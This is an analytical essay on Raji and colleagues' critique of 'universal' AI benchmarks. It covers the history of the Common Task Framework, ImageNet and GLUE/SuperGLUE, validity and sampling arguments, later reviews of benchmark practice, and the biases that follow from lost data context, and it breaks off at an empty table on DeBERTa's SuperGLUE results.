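# Raji et al.'s critique of universal benchmarks and what it means for evaluations presented as comprehensive

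## The 2021 paper and the ideas it relies on

Artificial intelligence researchers compare their systems using benchmarks, which are shared sets of test items with a fixed rule for scoring the answers. High scores on a few of these benchmarks have come to count as progress in "language understanding" or "visual understanding" in general. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Raji, Bender and colleagues argued that no benchmark can show such general progress. Every benchmark has a finite set of specific items from a particular setting, so a score on it cannot establish an ability that people take to apply everywhere.

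Five people wrote the paper: Inioluwa Deborah Raji of the Mozilla Foundation and the University of California, Berkeley; the linguists Emily M. Bender and Amandalynne Paullada of the University of Washington; and Emily Denton and Alex Hanna of Google Research. They published it at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, in a track for work on datasets and benchmarks, so they were addressing the people who build such tests. It is a position paper and contains no experiments. Its evidence is what benchmark makers wrote, how others used the results, and a fair amount of history. Two weeks before they posted it, the same five published a broader survey of how the field gathers and uses data, Paullada, Raji and colleagues' *Data and its (dis)contents* (2021). *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) still cites the benchmark paper.

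### The museum

The title comes from *Grover and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Museum*, a 1974 Sesame Street picture book by Norman Stiles and Daniel Wilcox (summarized on Muppet Wiki). Grover, a Muppet monster, visits a museum that claims to show everything in the whole wide world. Its rooms include Things You Find On a Wall, the Carrot Room and a Tall Hall. When Grover thinks there is nothing left to see, he comes to a door marked "Everything Else", opens it, and finds himself outdoors.

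Raji and colleagues take from the joke that the museum's rooms follow no plan and that adding more rooms would never make it complete. They think the same is true of a benchmark presented as a measure of a general ability.

The fact that a test is finite does not prove the point by itself. An opinion poll of a thousand people can tell us a good deal about a country because the pollster knows who belongs to the population and can choose people from it by a rule. Nobody has a list of all the situations that make up "understanding language", so nobody can sample from them in that way. The argument therefore depends less on the size of a test than on the other two properties Raji et al. name, that its items are specific and that they belong to a context.

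### The terms, with one example

People in the field use several of the key terms loosely, but one example can illustrate them all. Suppose human readers have marked a collection of sentences from film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. The *task* is to give each sentence the right mark. Raji and colleagues follow David Schlangen, who treats a task as a mapping from inputs to outputs. Researchers can specify the mapping by describing it or simply by pointing to a dataset, and machine learning researchers tend to do the latter. The *metric* is the rule that combines the individual answers into one number. Here it is accuracy, the share of correct marks, so 900 right out of 1,000 gives 90 percent.

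Under Raji and colleagues' definition, the sentences and the metric become a *benchmark* once a community of researchers adopts them as a common way to compare methods and lets them represent a task or an ability, in this case detecting sentiment. A dataset that nobody else uses is therefore not a benchmark, which is why a critique of benchmarks can include the habits of a research community.

This film-review test is a real one, and is one of nine in GLUE, the General Language Understanding Evaluation. GLUE is a *suite*, a set of benchmarks that researchers report together, often with one combined score. The best system in *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) had an overall score of 70.0, the average of 90.4 on film reviews, 33.6 on telling grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, and seven other results. The 90.4 is a percentage of correct answers, while the 33.6 is a correlation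 coefficient multiplied by 100, on which uninformed guessing scores zero. Every system has the same 65.1 on a task about pronouns, because none could beat the strategy of always giving the most common answer, and the team entered that strategy's score for all of them. The average can still rank systems, but it is much harder to say what a score of 70 measures.

A *construct* is the thing a test's makers want to measure but cannot observe directly. For the film reviews, it might be the ability to tell how a writer feels about something. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about the construct. Suppose a system marks 95 percent of the sentences correctly because it has learned to look for words like "superb" and "dull". Its score is decent evidence that it can classify film reviews but poor evidence that it can tell how people feel.

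*Content validity* is the extent to which a test's items represent all the important parts of the construct. A test made of sentences from film reviews contains no letters to a landlord or text messages between friends. It would leave those parts of the ability untested even if a system read the reviews exactly as a person does.

Raji and colleagues define construct validity as how well a dataset and its metrics represent a task. They do not define content validity, although much of their argument is about it. Inferring an ability from a benchmark takes two steps, from dataset to task and from task to ability, and their definition covers only the first. For example, a thousand film-review sentences may represent the task of labelling film reviews as positive or negative very well, while that task represents the understanding of sentiment badly. Raji and colleagues mostly dispute the second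 step, and no calculation settles whether it is sound. They quote Bowman (a co-creator of GLUE) and Dahl, who knew of "no simple test" for whether a benchmark validly measures an ability.

### The Common Task Framework

Benchmarks started out as a way to choose between computers, not as measures of mental ability. Buyers used them this way in the 1960s, and in the 1970s the United States government ran mock programs for jobs such as file management before it bought a machine. A file management test is useful to a buyer who wants a machine for that job.

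The version of benchmarking that AI research inherited came out of a dispute over funding. In *Fred Jelinek* (2010), an obituary of a speech recognition pioneer, Mark Liberman traces it to John R. Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories. In 1966, Pierce chaired a committee whose report persuaded the government to stop funding machine translation. Three years later, he criticized speech recognition research more harshly in a letter to an acoustics journal: "To sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamour." He called the work "an experience, not an experiment" because researchers built elaborate systems that failed in obscure ways, and nobody learned anything definite from the failures.

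(Raji and colleagues call this critic Wendell Pierce, in the published version of their paper as well. It should be John. The sentence they quote about researchers "deceived by the glamour" of theory is also a later writer's summary of Pierce's view, and not Pierce's own wording. Neither slip touches their argument.)

Jelinek's group at IBM, which took up speech recognition in 1972, turned the work into experiments by comparing rival methods on the same data, with a metric that a computer could apply. In 1986 Charles Wayne adopted the idea for a new speech programme at DARPA, the American military's research agency, and made the research groups compete. An abstract for a talk at the 2011 meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science describes the original purpose as insurance against fraud.

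The Common Task Framework, as people now call it, has three ingredients: public training data, enrolled competitors and a scoring referee. The training data might be recordings with their correct transcripts. The competitors all use it to build systems for the same job. The referee keeps back other recordings, runs each system on them, and counts the errors by a rule that everyone knows in advance, so a system's score doesn't depend on the appeal of the theory behind it.

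Researchers complained at first that the constant testing made them feel as if they were back in kindergarten. Then, as Liberman tells it, the advantages became clear. Newcomers could join in because the organisers supplied the problem and the data. Funders could watch error rates fall even when there was no product to show. Over the decades, many small improvements made speech recognition and machine translation work well enough for many uses, without any great breakthrough.

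Raji and colleagues argue that the method suited these tasks because they were practical and tightly scoped. A user of speech recognition wants a transcript, and the referee scores transcripts. The remaining question of validity is whether the test recordings are like the speech the system will meet in use, which is manageable because one can listen to both.

This account simplifies the history a little. Jelinek's team was working toward general dictation when most researchers who stayed in the field limited themselves to small vocabularies and isolated words. DARPA later extended the method to summarisation, where the correct output is far less obvious. So "narrow" cannot just mean a small subject. The early tasks were suitable because people could state what a good output was without mentioning the dataset.

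That condition no longer holds when the task becomes "general language understanding". The referee can still keep test items secret, count errors fairly and rank systems honestly. But understanding has no equivalent of a transcript to check against, so the dataset has to define what it tests, and a fair count of errors cannot show that the definition is a good one. Raji and colleagues go further and say that the framework, stretched in this way, now promotes the "glamour and deceit" it was built to prevent. Their history at least supports the irony that a method trusted for holding people to exact claims now makes vague claims seem trustworthy.

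### ImageNet and GLUE

The authors work through two cases, one from computer vision and one from language.

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs organised around WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. Deng, Dong and colleagues (*ImageNet*, 2009) set out to find 500 to 1,000 pictures for each of most of WordNet's roughly 80,000 noun concepts. They collected candidate pictures through image search engines, then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to check that each picture matched its concept. The version they described in 2009 had 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories, under twelve headings such as mammal, vehicle, furniture and fruit. Those categories covered under 7 percent of WordNet's noun concepts, but there were about twenty times as many of them as in the usual test sets of the day.

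ImageNet's creators wrote in 2009 that it "aims to provide the most comprehensive and diverse coverage of the image world". Raji and colleagues quote the phrase about coverage as the creators' description of what ImageNet represented. The creators therefore overclaimed less than the quotation suggests, but this does less to defend the idea itself, since the critics think no dataset could cover the image world.

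People made larger claims about ImageNet later, as it became a benchmark. An annual contest used 1,000 of its categories, and between 2010 and 2017 the winning accuracy rose from 71.8 to 97.3 percent. Fei-Fei Li, who led the project, spoke of mapping "the entire world of objects" and called large-scale object recognition the "north star" of computer vision. Raji and colleagues also point to people who took rising ImageNet scores as a sign of progress towards general-purpose AI, a much broader goal than classifying photographs.

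GLUE began with a broader ambition. Wang and colleagues open their paper by calling the human ability to understand language "general", "flexible" and "robust", and complain that most systems handle only the task they were made for. Their nine tasks are all in English, and nearly all are classification tasks. Two use single sentences and seven use pairs, for example to test whether two questions from a website mean the same thing or whether one statement follows from another. But when they compare GLUE with a rival suite in the same paper, they describe GLUE's contents as a "circumscribed set of tasks".

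Systems caught up with GLUE in little more than a year. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) introduced SuperGLUE, a harder suite of eight tasks that they hoped would measure progress toward "general-purpose language understanding technologies for English". Raji and colleagues describe both suites as "designed to provide a general-purpose evaluation of language understanding", but the phrase comes from the SuperGLUE paper, where it refers only to GLUE.

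The figures that prompted SuperGLUE support the critique, and they came from GLUE's own makers. By July 2019 the best GLUE score was 88.4, against an estimated 87.1 for people without special training. But on GLUE's hand-built diagnostic set, 1,100 labelled examples that test things like negation and logical inference, people scored 0.80 out of 1 and machines 0.42. So machines had passed people on the score meant to summarise general language understanding, but were far behind on skills that are plainly part of it. Wang and colleagues concluded that GLUE could no longer measure progress towards its larger goals, though there was still plenty of room for improvement. The gap between the score and what it was meant to measure did not depend on those now-obsolete models being weak, and the makers' remedy, SuperGLUE, was another suite with the same aim.

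### What the authors argue, and what they leave alone

Raji and colleagues make three criticisms of universal benchmarks. First, the design of the tasks is limited because benchmark makers assemble what is easily available, with no theory of the ability the tasks should represent. Second, data and results lose their context, so material that contains the biases and judgements of particular sources is treated as a neutral picture of the world. Third, the research community misuses the benchmarks by treating a few of them as the definition of progress and using them to support claims beyond what they were designed to test.

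Raji et al. explicitly say that they do not deny the usefulness of benchmarks. They object to framing them as universal. A team can still use a film-review test to find out which of two methods labels more reviews correctly. Raji et al. also do not predict that AI systems will turn out to be weak. They question what anyone can conclude from a score beyond performance on the test itself, whether the score is perfect or poor.

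Raji et al. also set artificial general intelligence aside. They examine the claim that a test measures one kind of skill, such as vision or language, independently of where anyone uses it, and they call this the logically prior issue. That seems right, because a suite that cannot establish general competence in language can hardly establish it in everything. They also confine themselves to benchmarks made of datasets and say little about demonstrations in which a program plays chess or Go, though they suggest other ways of examining what a system can do.

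A person who knows a language can use it for any task that involves the language. Raji and colleagues concede that a suite of tasks could test for something similar in a machine, namely whether what it learned on one task carries over to another. They call this a specific and potentially well-defined kind of generality. GLUE includes tasks with very little training data to test for it, since a system would have to draw on what it had learned elsewhere to do them well. A good result would show transfer among nine English tasks, and the dispute is over whether that supports a claim of "general language understanding".

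## How tasks are chosen and why the choice limits the claim

How strongly GLUE's nine tasks can support a claim about language in general depends on how they were chosen. Raji and colleagues expected the choice to be systematic or guided by a theory, but ImageNet and GLUE look to them more like "samples of convenience", items picked because they were easy to get, with no rule to make them represent anything larger.

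Kiri Wagstaff, whom Raji et al. quote, made a similar complaint in 2012 about a popular collection of datasets at the University of California, Irvine. Researchers had competed for years to build the best classifier of irises or mushrooms, but Wagstaff saw no effect on botany or mycology, and it was unclear whether scientists in those fields needed such a classifier.

### From WordNet to a thousand categories

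ImageNet's makers did not draw up their own list of categories. Deng and colleagues took over WordNet's, which other people had built for a different purpose. Of the twelve branches they had filled in by 2009, five are groups of animals with backbones, and none covers clothing or buildings. (Raji and colleagues write as if all of ImageNet's labels came from these twelve. But the number describes an early stage, and they go on to discuss offensive categories in a "person" branch, which is not one of the twelve.)

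*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) describes how the organisers chose the shorter list of categories that the annual contest needed. For the first contest, they drew categories at random from those ImageNet had at the time, then removed obscure ones by hand. They allowed no category that contained another, so the list could not include both "dog" and "beagle". In 2011 they changed 321 categories, partly to drop ones like "New Zealand beach", where it is hard to say which part of the picture is the object. In 2012 they replaced 90 categories with breeds of dog, to test finer distinctions, and then kept the list unchanged.

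Raji and colleagues cite "New Zealand beach" as a sign of how arbitrary the categories are, although the organisers had removed it by the second year. The random draw is a proper sampling rule, so "convenience" does not describe it well. But a random sample of ImageNet's categories can support conclusions only about ImageNet's categories, which were the ones its makers had filled so far. Later changes by hand made the sample less representative even of those. Dog breeds make up at least 9 percent of the final list because the organisers wanted a harder contest, so their share does not reflect how much of vision consists of telling dogs apart.

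### How the tasks got into GLUE and SuperGLUE

Wang and colleagues divide GLUE's nine tasks into two single-sentence tasks, three similarity or paraphrase tasks, and four inference tasks. Raji and colleagues are imprecise about the total, writing "eight or nine" in one place and counting only two similarity tasks in another, which makes eight.

Raji and colleagues also make a more important error about how GLUE's tasks were chosen. They say its makers gathered 30 proposals through an informal survey of colleagues and filtered them by licensing, format and difficulty. That is roughly how SuperGLUE's tasks were chosen, except that its makers used a public call, which was more open than an informal survey. GLUE's process was less formal than Raji and colleagues suggest. Its makers created no new datasets and picked existing ones that language researchers had "implicitly agreed upon" as challenging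 and interesting. They passed over many tasks from an earlier suite because those were too much like sentiment analysis or because systems had nearly solved them.

For SuperGLUE, Wang and colleagues received about 30 task proposals. They wanted tasks that tested whether a system understood English text, that most college-educated English speakers could do, and that the best systems of 2019 could not yet do well. They also required answers that a computer could mark, existing public training data, and a licence that let researchers share the data, and they preferred simple formats. They rejected many proposals because the licence was unsuitable, the format was too complicated, or systems already did too well. They then tested people and the language model BERT on the rest, and dropped tasks that people could not do without long training or on which BERT already scored too high. Eight tasks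 remained, including the two hardest from GLUE.

These conditions are all sensible for a contest, but they limit what it covers. Because a computer has to mark the answers, no task in SuperGLUE requires a system to draft a letter or summarise a report. The suite can also test only abilities for which somebody had already collected training data. The difficulty condition weakens a general claim most, because it makes the selection of tasks depend on how well existing systems do on them. A teacher who drops every question that last year's class answered correctly can still use the exam to rank this year's pupils, but their marks will not show how much of the syllabus they know.

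Wang and colleagues gave all eight tasks equal weight, "lacking a fair criterion" for anything else. One task has 146 test questions about pronouns and another has about 10,000 questions about news articles, so a single pronoun question counts roughly 70 times as much towards the total as a single news question. Weighting by number of questions would be no better, because the size of a dataset mostly reflects how cheap it was to make.

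GLUE's makers did work in the order Raji and colleagues would like for their separate diagnostic set. They first listed the features of language they wanted to test, under four broad headings and 33 finer ones, and then wrote sentence pairs for each. Raji and colleagues' complaint that GLUE lacks the proper handling of negation is therefore half right, because the diagnostic set tests for it but the results do not count towards the score. The makers also warned against treating this set as a measure of overall performance. They wrote that its categories were "not based on any particular linguistic theory", and that inference between sentences is a task with "no natural input distribution", meaning that there is no existing population of sentence pairs from which to draw a fair sample.

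### Knowledge of language and knowledge of the world

Raji and colleagues also object to the mixture of tasks in GLUE and SuperGLUE, which they think treats linguistic knowledge and knowledge of the world as problems of the same size. They argue that linguistic knowledge is relatively self-contained, while knowledge of the world is open-ended. Someone who has learned how "not" works in newspaper English can use it when reading a novel, but learning one part of what there is to know about the world may not help with the next.

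SuperGLUE's examples illustrate the difference. In one, Mark tells Pete lies about himself and Pete puts them in a book. The next sentence is "He should have been more truthful", and the system has to decide whether "he" is Pete. Grammar allows either man, so choosing Mark requires knowing something about lying. Another item gives a passage that names only the Coca-Cola Company as the bottler of a root beer brand, and asks whether the root beer is a Pepsi product.

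Sometimes a system must ignore what it knows about the world. In one example, it is given a text reporting that Dana Reeve, widow of the actor Christopher Reeve, has died of lung cancer, and must decide whether it follows that Christopher Reeve had an accident. He did have a famous riding accident in 1995, but the right answer is no, because this does not follow from the text. The overall score averages results from this task with results from another that requires the system to use its knowledge of the world.

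A few hundred well-chosen items might cover the main constructions of English grammar, but no set that size could cover everything people know, from lying to soft drinks. A good score therefore supports a broader conclusion about grammar than about knowledge, and someone who sees only the average cannot tell how much of it comes from either.

Raji and colleagues agree that understanding language takes both linguistic and world knowledge, so a test of understanding that left out the world would be worse. They object to combining the two in one number and then comparing it with human understanding in general. GLUE's diagnostic set does label logic and world knowledge separately, so it is a little unfair that the sentence they quote as evidence of the mixture describes that set. The line between linguistic and world knowledge is not sharp, and GLUE's makers filed names of people and places under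 word meaning while admitting that they were close to world knowledge. SuperGLUE also excludes specialist material such as medical notes, which limits the world knowledge being tested to what an educated adult might know, though nobody could list all of that.

Raji and colleagues add that understanding involves working out what the other person has in mind, which no text-only task can test thoroughly. One SuperGLUE task comes close by having a model judge how committed a writer seems to be to the truth of a clause, but the model reads a stranger's finished text rather than talking with someone who can reply.

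### Why being finite is not the problem

The arithmetic behind opinion polls also applies to benchmarks. Suppose a system correctly answers 90 percent of 1,000 items drawn at random from a much larger collection. The standard error is the square root of 0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000, or about 0.0095, so we can be 95 percent confident that the system's accuracy on the whole collection is within about 2 percentage points of 90 percent. This margin is practically the same whether the collection contains a million items or a trillion.

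The calculation requires a *test domain*, which is the full set of situations to which the score is meant to apply, and a rule that gives each situation in it a known chance of selection. Without these, a larger test gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. With 100,000 sentences from film reviews, the margin of error falls to about 0.2 points, but that margin doesn't account for how results might differ on other kinds of text, such as letters to a landlord.

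A general conclusion can rest on a theory instead of a random sample. A chemist can report the melting point of gold after melting one pure piece, because there is good theoretical reason to expect all pure pieces to behave alike. Benchmark makers could generalize from a few tasks in the same way if they had a theory of language understanding that identified which tasks could stand in for which others. This is presumably why Raji and colleagues ask for either a systematic choice of tasks or a theory. Their objection holds only against benchmarks that have neither, such as GLUE with its nine tasks.

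A test maker can often define a domain to sample from by making a narrower claim. The root beer question comes from a SuperGLUE task built on yes-or-no questions that people typed into Google, each paired with a Wikipedia paragraph that answers it. Such questions form a real population that a test maker could sample. The results would support a claim about answering those questions, which is useful but considerably narrower than a claim about general language understanding.

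A more ambitious evaluator could sample from records of everything people ask an AI system. That domain would be far broader, but it would change as people learned what the system can do, so last year's sample may represent this year's requests badly. Pollsters handle the same problem with public opinion by dating their polls and running new ones. A general claim about a changing domain is still possible, but maintaining it takes more work.

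The objection is strongest where the domain is "any use of language", including uses that nobody has recorded or thought of yet. Even with a complete list, somebody would have to decide how much each use should count. A lawyer and a novelist could accept every individual result about a system and still disagree about its average, because one cares about contracts and the other about dialogue. SuperGLUE's makers could find no fair way to weight even eight tasks. I think Raji and colleagues are right that nobody can build a neutral, universal test, but the reason is that someone has to choose the domain and the weights, not that a test can include only a limited number of tasks.

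### What an untested share does to a score

Suppose, for the sake of argument, that somebody has settled the domain and the weights. A suite covers a share *c* of the domain, and a system scores *s* on that part. Call its unknown score on the rest *u*. Its performance over the whole domain is then

*c* × *s* + (1 − *c*) × *u*

Nobody has measured *u*, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Overall performance therefore lies between *cs* and *cs* + (1 − *c*). If the suite covers 60 percent of the domain and the system scores 90 percent there, the range runs from 0.54 to 0.94. (This is an illustration, and Raji and colleagues make no such calculation.)

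The width of the range is 1 − *c*, or 0.4 here, whatever the system scores. A perfect score on the same suite would give a range from 0.6 to 1. Adding more questions of the kind the suite already has would not narrow the range. The upper end is above the system's actual score of 0.9 because the system may do better on the untested part, so incomplete coverage can make a score too low as well as too high.

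In practice, people usually assume something about how the system performs on the untested part. If there were good reasons to believe that it scores at least 0.7 there, the range would shrink to between 0.82 and 0.94. But the general claim would then depend heavily on those reasons, and whoever makes it ought to state them. The example also assumes that *c* is known. "Language understanding" has no agreed domain, so no one can calculate a share of it.

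### A review of 445 benchmarks

ImageNet and GLUE are only two cases. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how developers made 445 benchmarks for large language models. Raji is a co-author, and the paper builds on the 2021 paper's definition of a benchmark, so it is not a wholly independent check on the critique.

The review began with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189. A language model, GPT-4o mini, screened out articles that did not fit the review's basic criteria, which left 522. Twenty-nine experts read the remaining articles, kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered a set of questions about each one.

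Of the 445 articles, 78.2 percent define what their benchmark is meant to measure. The reviewers judged 47.8 percent of those definitions contested, meaning that the thing being measured, such as "harmlessness", has many possible definitions or no clear one. This implies that only about 41 percent of the benchmarks have a widely agreed definition. Without one, it is hard to begin describing a test domain.

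The reviewers also recorded how the makers chose their items. Many makers used more than one method. In *targeted* sampling, they define a space of tasks and deliberately pick items from across it. In *criterion* sampling, they filter a larger collection by stated rules.

| Way of choosing items | Used at least in part | Used alone |
|---|---|---|
| Convenience | 39.3% | 12.3% |
| Targeted | 55.2% | 17.5% |
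| Criterion | 46.2% | 10.8% |
| Random | 17.1% | 7.0% |

The convenience figure combines the 12.3 percent of benchmarks that used only convenience samples with the 27.0 percent that used them for part of the test. These numbers support Raji and colleagues less than one might expect, because most of the benchmarks did not rely on convenience samples and more than half involved some deliberate attempt to cover a space of tasks. But random sampling, which would justify a margin of error like a pollster's, is rare.

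Borrowed questions can leave gaps in a benchmark that nobody intended. Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, an American mathematics competition that does not allow calculators. Its question writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a benchmark made of AIME questions will not show how a model copes with awkward numbers.

Just over half of the articles (53.4 percent) offer some evidence that the benchmark measures what it should. The bar was low, since this evidence could include the makers' own suggestion that their design captured what users want better than earlier designs did.

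The review has its own weaknesses. Two reviewers independently coded a random 46 of the papers, and their average agreement was 0.524, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. For a yes-or-no question, that means giving the same answer about 76 percent of the time. The review's percentages are therefore less precise than their decimal places suggest, especially for judgements such as whether a definition is contested. The review also covers only conference papers, so it omits benchmarks that AI companies released on their own. Many of the benchmarks it does include have modest aims. A convenience sample is not a problem if a paper claims nothing beyond the sample, and the review does not report how many of the 39.3 percent claimed more.

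### Looking at the items themselves

Bean and colleagues read what makers wrote about their benchmarks. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for searching the test items themselves, about 70,000 from more than 20 suites. When a user types in an interest, such as "understanding geopolitical tensions in Southeast Asia", a language model turns it into three sample test questions in different formats, which resemble benchmark items more closely than the user's phrase does. The tool converts these questions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and finds the stored items with the most similar lists. A language model then removes obviously irrelevant items. The search takes about five seconds.

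To look for gaps in coverage, Diddee and colleagues took 20 broad abilities, varied each in one respect, and had a language model judge what share of the retrieved items were relevant. For writing a function, the share was 0.867 in Python, 0.741 in C++, 0.286 in Java and 0.100 in Go. For debugging, it ranged from 0.867 for syntax errors to 0.269 for memory leaks. So a good average on "coding" may mostly reflect short Python exercises.

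These figures are shares of the search results, not of the database. The 0.100 means that only about one in ten of the tool's best matches for Go was relevant, which suggests that the collection contains few relevant items. A plain keyword search produced the same general pattern, so the search method probably didn't cause the gaps. But the gaps do depend on the collection. HumanEval, which is in Python, is the only benchmark in its published list devoted to programming, and a collection with more programming tests might look quite different. A language model also proposed the variations and judged relevance. When ten human practitioners rated a selection of items from the tool's other searches, their ratings matched the model's only loosely, and they often disagreed with one another about whether an item was relevant or partly relevant.

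Diddee and colleagues also tested *convergent validity*, the degree to which different tests of the same thing agree. They ranked eight fairly small models on an established benchmark, then on items about the same subject that the tool had found in other benchmarks. Because small sets of items can reorder models by chance, they repeatedly drew equally small samples from the established benchmark to see how much sampling alone changed the ranking. They kept only subjects where human raters had found the retrieved items at least partly relevant on average.

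The two rankings agreed well for some subjects but nearly reversed for others. On knowledge of Hinduism, the models that ranked highest on a multiple-choice test from the BIG-bench suite ranked near the bottom on items from HellaSwag, where a system has to choose a plausible continuation of a passage. Someone who wanted a model that knew about Hinduism would have picked a different one depending on which items they used.

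The two sets of items test different things. One BIG-bench question is about which god is associated with a flying elephant, and the test it comes from covers the hierarchy of deities but not the origins of the sacred texts. A HellaSwag item begins with advice on learning about ancient Hinduism, but a reader could probably choose a sensible continuation without knowing anything about the religion. Part of the disagreement may therefore come from items that mention Hinduism without testing knowledge of it.

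## How context is lost between the data and the headline claim

People who hear that a system scores well on "Hinduism" or "coding" rarely look at the test questions. They see a name and a number, and each step from the data to the announcement tends to remove information they need to interpret the number. Raji and colleagues call this de-contextualisation and think it helps explain why people mistake particular benchmarks for general ones.

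### Where the data come from

In *No Classification without Representation*, Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017) tried to work out where ImageNet's photographs came from. They used web addresses and surrounding text to assign a country to as many as they could of the 14 million images in a 2011 release. About 45 percent of the images they located came from the United States, 1 percent from China and 2.1 percent from India, though China and India each have more than a sixth of the world's people. The percentages are rough because the team could not place every image, and those they placed may not be typical.

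Raji and colleagues cite the study by Shankar and colleagues but give India's share of ImageNet images as 1.2 percent, apparently swapping the digits of 2.1. They also write that over 60 percent of ImageNet's images came from a few Western countries. Shankar and colleagues give the 60 percent figure for Open Images, another collection they examined. They found much the same imbalance in both collections, so these mistakes don't undermine Raji and colleagues' argument.

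To see whether the imbalance mattered, Shankar's team asked people in Hyderabad, India, to find web pictures that matched certain labels and came from their own communities. A system trained on ImageNet was far less likely to recognise bridegrooms in these pictures than in the standard test set, and it tended to mistake them for chain mail. The people in Hyderabad also struggled to find anyone from their own communities for labels like "infielder", a baseball position.

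A system can score well on the standard test and still fail on pictures from India. If 2.1 percent of the test pictures come from India, getting every one of them wrong lowers accuracy by only 2.1 points. Shankar and colleagues think the problems start when others adopt a dataset for purposes its makers did not intend, and they do not blame the makers.

Information about when the data was collected can also be lost. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 110 papers on the faults of benchmarks, describes a system that seemed very good at finding collapsed lungs in X-rays. It was actually detecting chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat the condition, because most of the positive images showed patients who already had one. Its performance dropped by over 20 percent when researchers removed those images. Nobody could have spotted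 the problem from the accuracy figure alone, though a doctor who knew when the hospital took the X-rays might have guessed it.

Headline claims based on GLUE and SuperGLUE mostly lose the context of which language was tested. Both suites test English, and Raji and colleagues object to treating English as "language" in the abstract. They also describe the material as a very specific subset of American English, which isn't quite right, because Wang and colleagues list British fiction and articles from the *Daily Mail*, a British newspaper, among SuperGLUE's sources, along with Wikipedia, Google queries, blogs and a photography encyclopedia. These sources are still a narrow selection of what people write in English, let alone in other languages. Wang and colleagues did include "for English" when they stated SuperGLUE's aim, but other people can easily drop that qualification when they repeat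 the result.

### Whether a dataset can be neutral

Raji and colleagues conclude that "there is no neutral or universal dataset". They mean at least two things by this, and someone could accept one without the other.

Every dataset is drawn from particular sources and leaves people and things out. This is a factual claim that anyone can check by counting, and ImageNet's critics and defenders can agree that about 45 percent of its images come from the United States. Its makers tried to broaden its coverage by translating their search terms into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian.

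More data could close some of the gaps, but someone would still have to choose the proportions, just as someone has to choose the weights of tasks in a suite. If photographs matched the world's population, about 4 percent would come from the United States. That would suit a test of whether a system works equally well for everyone, but not a test for a company whose customers are mostly American. A dataset that isn't neutral can still be right for a particular purpose, so its creators should state that purpose.

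Raji and colleagues' political claim is that gaps in the data often affect people who have no say in how the data are made, and that presenting such data as neutral is irresponsible because it hides the harm. They point out that well-known face datasets contain too few transgender people and too few people who are neither white nor Western, and that ImageNet has included racial slurs as labels. These examples show that omissions and labels can hurt particular groups, but not how often this happens. Some omissions, such as the lack of clothing in ImageNet's early categories, look like accidents of the order in which the work was done.

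Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, extend the political argument from the data to the whole practice of benchmarking. They use the work of the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who described five "faces" of oppression, and argue that benchmarking shows four of them:

- *Exploitation*: researchers everywhere put work into raising scores, while large companies are best placed to turn the gains into profit and influence.
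- *Marginalisation*: groups without enough computing power cannot compete, and those who work on less common languages get little recognition because prominent benchmarks ignore those languages.
- *Powerlessness*: users and many skilled researchers have to accept standards that they had no part in setting and cannot effectively challenge.
- *Cultural imperialism*: one group's idea of a good answer becomes the standard for everybody.

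Branford and Kraft call this an *avoidable structural injustice*, the philosopher McKeown's term for harm that arises largely from ordinary, well-meant behaviour and that powerful actors could prevent but don't. They do not think anyone designed benchmarking to have this effect.

Their most concrete argument is about incentives. Data cost money to collect and check, and if a benchmark's questions are mainly about the West, a company has less reason to gather better data about Asia or Africa because doing so won't improve its score. They cite an analysis of 20 question-answering benchmarks, by Kraft and two others, in which several had too many questions about men and Western places. This is evidence of the imbalance, but they don't measure its effect on what companies collect. A company with many customers in India has a reason to improve its system there regardless of what the benchmarks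 test.

Whether this amounts to injustice depends on what else could have happened. One possible defence is that advanced AI research is expensive, so some people will always be left out. Branford and Kraft call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, because benchmarks help to define advanced research as the expensive kind. Their objection holds only if cheaper lines of research would have been worth pursuing, which may well be true but is hard to demonstrate. Either way, a benchmark score supports claims only about the people, places and languages in the test.

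Eriksson and colleagues report a strong consensus that benchmarks carry particular views of the world. But they started their search from Raji and colleagues' paper and kept only work that was mainly about problems with benchmarks, so agreement within that group is weak evidence of agreement in the wider field.

### What an average leaves out

Reducing results to a single number discards detail, even when the dataset is well documented. Wagstaff (2012), in *Machine Learning that Matters*, argued that accuracy on different tasks can have "the same range, but not the same meaning". An accuracy of 80 percent may be good enough for identifying irises, but judging whether a wild mushroom is safe to eat may require 99 percent or more.

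Suppose two systems each classify 1,000 irises and 1,000 mushrooms. System A gets 99 percent of the irises and 81 percent of the mushrooms right, while System B gets 81 percent of the irises and 99 percent of the mushrooms right. Both average 90 percent, but 190 of A's 200 mistakes are about mushrooms, compared with only 10 of B's 200. If a mistake about a mushroom does 100 times as much harm as a mistake about an iris, A's mistakes do about 16 times as much harm as B's.

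Separate scores for irises and mushrooms would show this difference, which is one argument for disaggregated analysis (reporting results by group or condition). But they would not show which kinds of mistakes a system made, because accuracy counts all mistakes equally. Two systems could both score 99 percent on mushrooms even if one threw away ten good mushrooms and the other approved ten poisonous ones.

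Wagstaff also surveyed 152 papers from a leading machine-learning conference in 2011. Of these, 148 included experiments, but only one of those interpreted its results in terms of the field the data came from.

Wagstaff also claims, too strongly, that an average across datasets gives no useful information about how widely a method works or what difference it makes. If one system is better on every task, it has the higher average under any choice of weights, so the average ranks the two correctly. But the ranking can depend on the weights when each system leads on some tasks.

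This happened on SuperGLUE when Microsoft's language model DeBERTa passed the human score. An updated version of the model's paper, *DeBERTa* (2020), gives the January 2021 results for each task. The table shows the results for the best version of the model, an ensemble of several models. For tasks with two metrics, it shows their mean, as in SuperGLUE's own scoring.

| Task | People | DeBERTa | Difference |
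|---|---|---|---|
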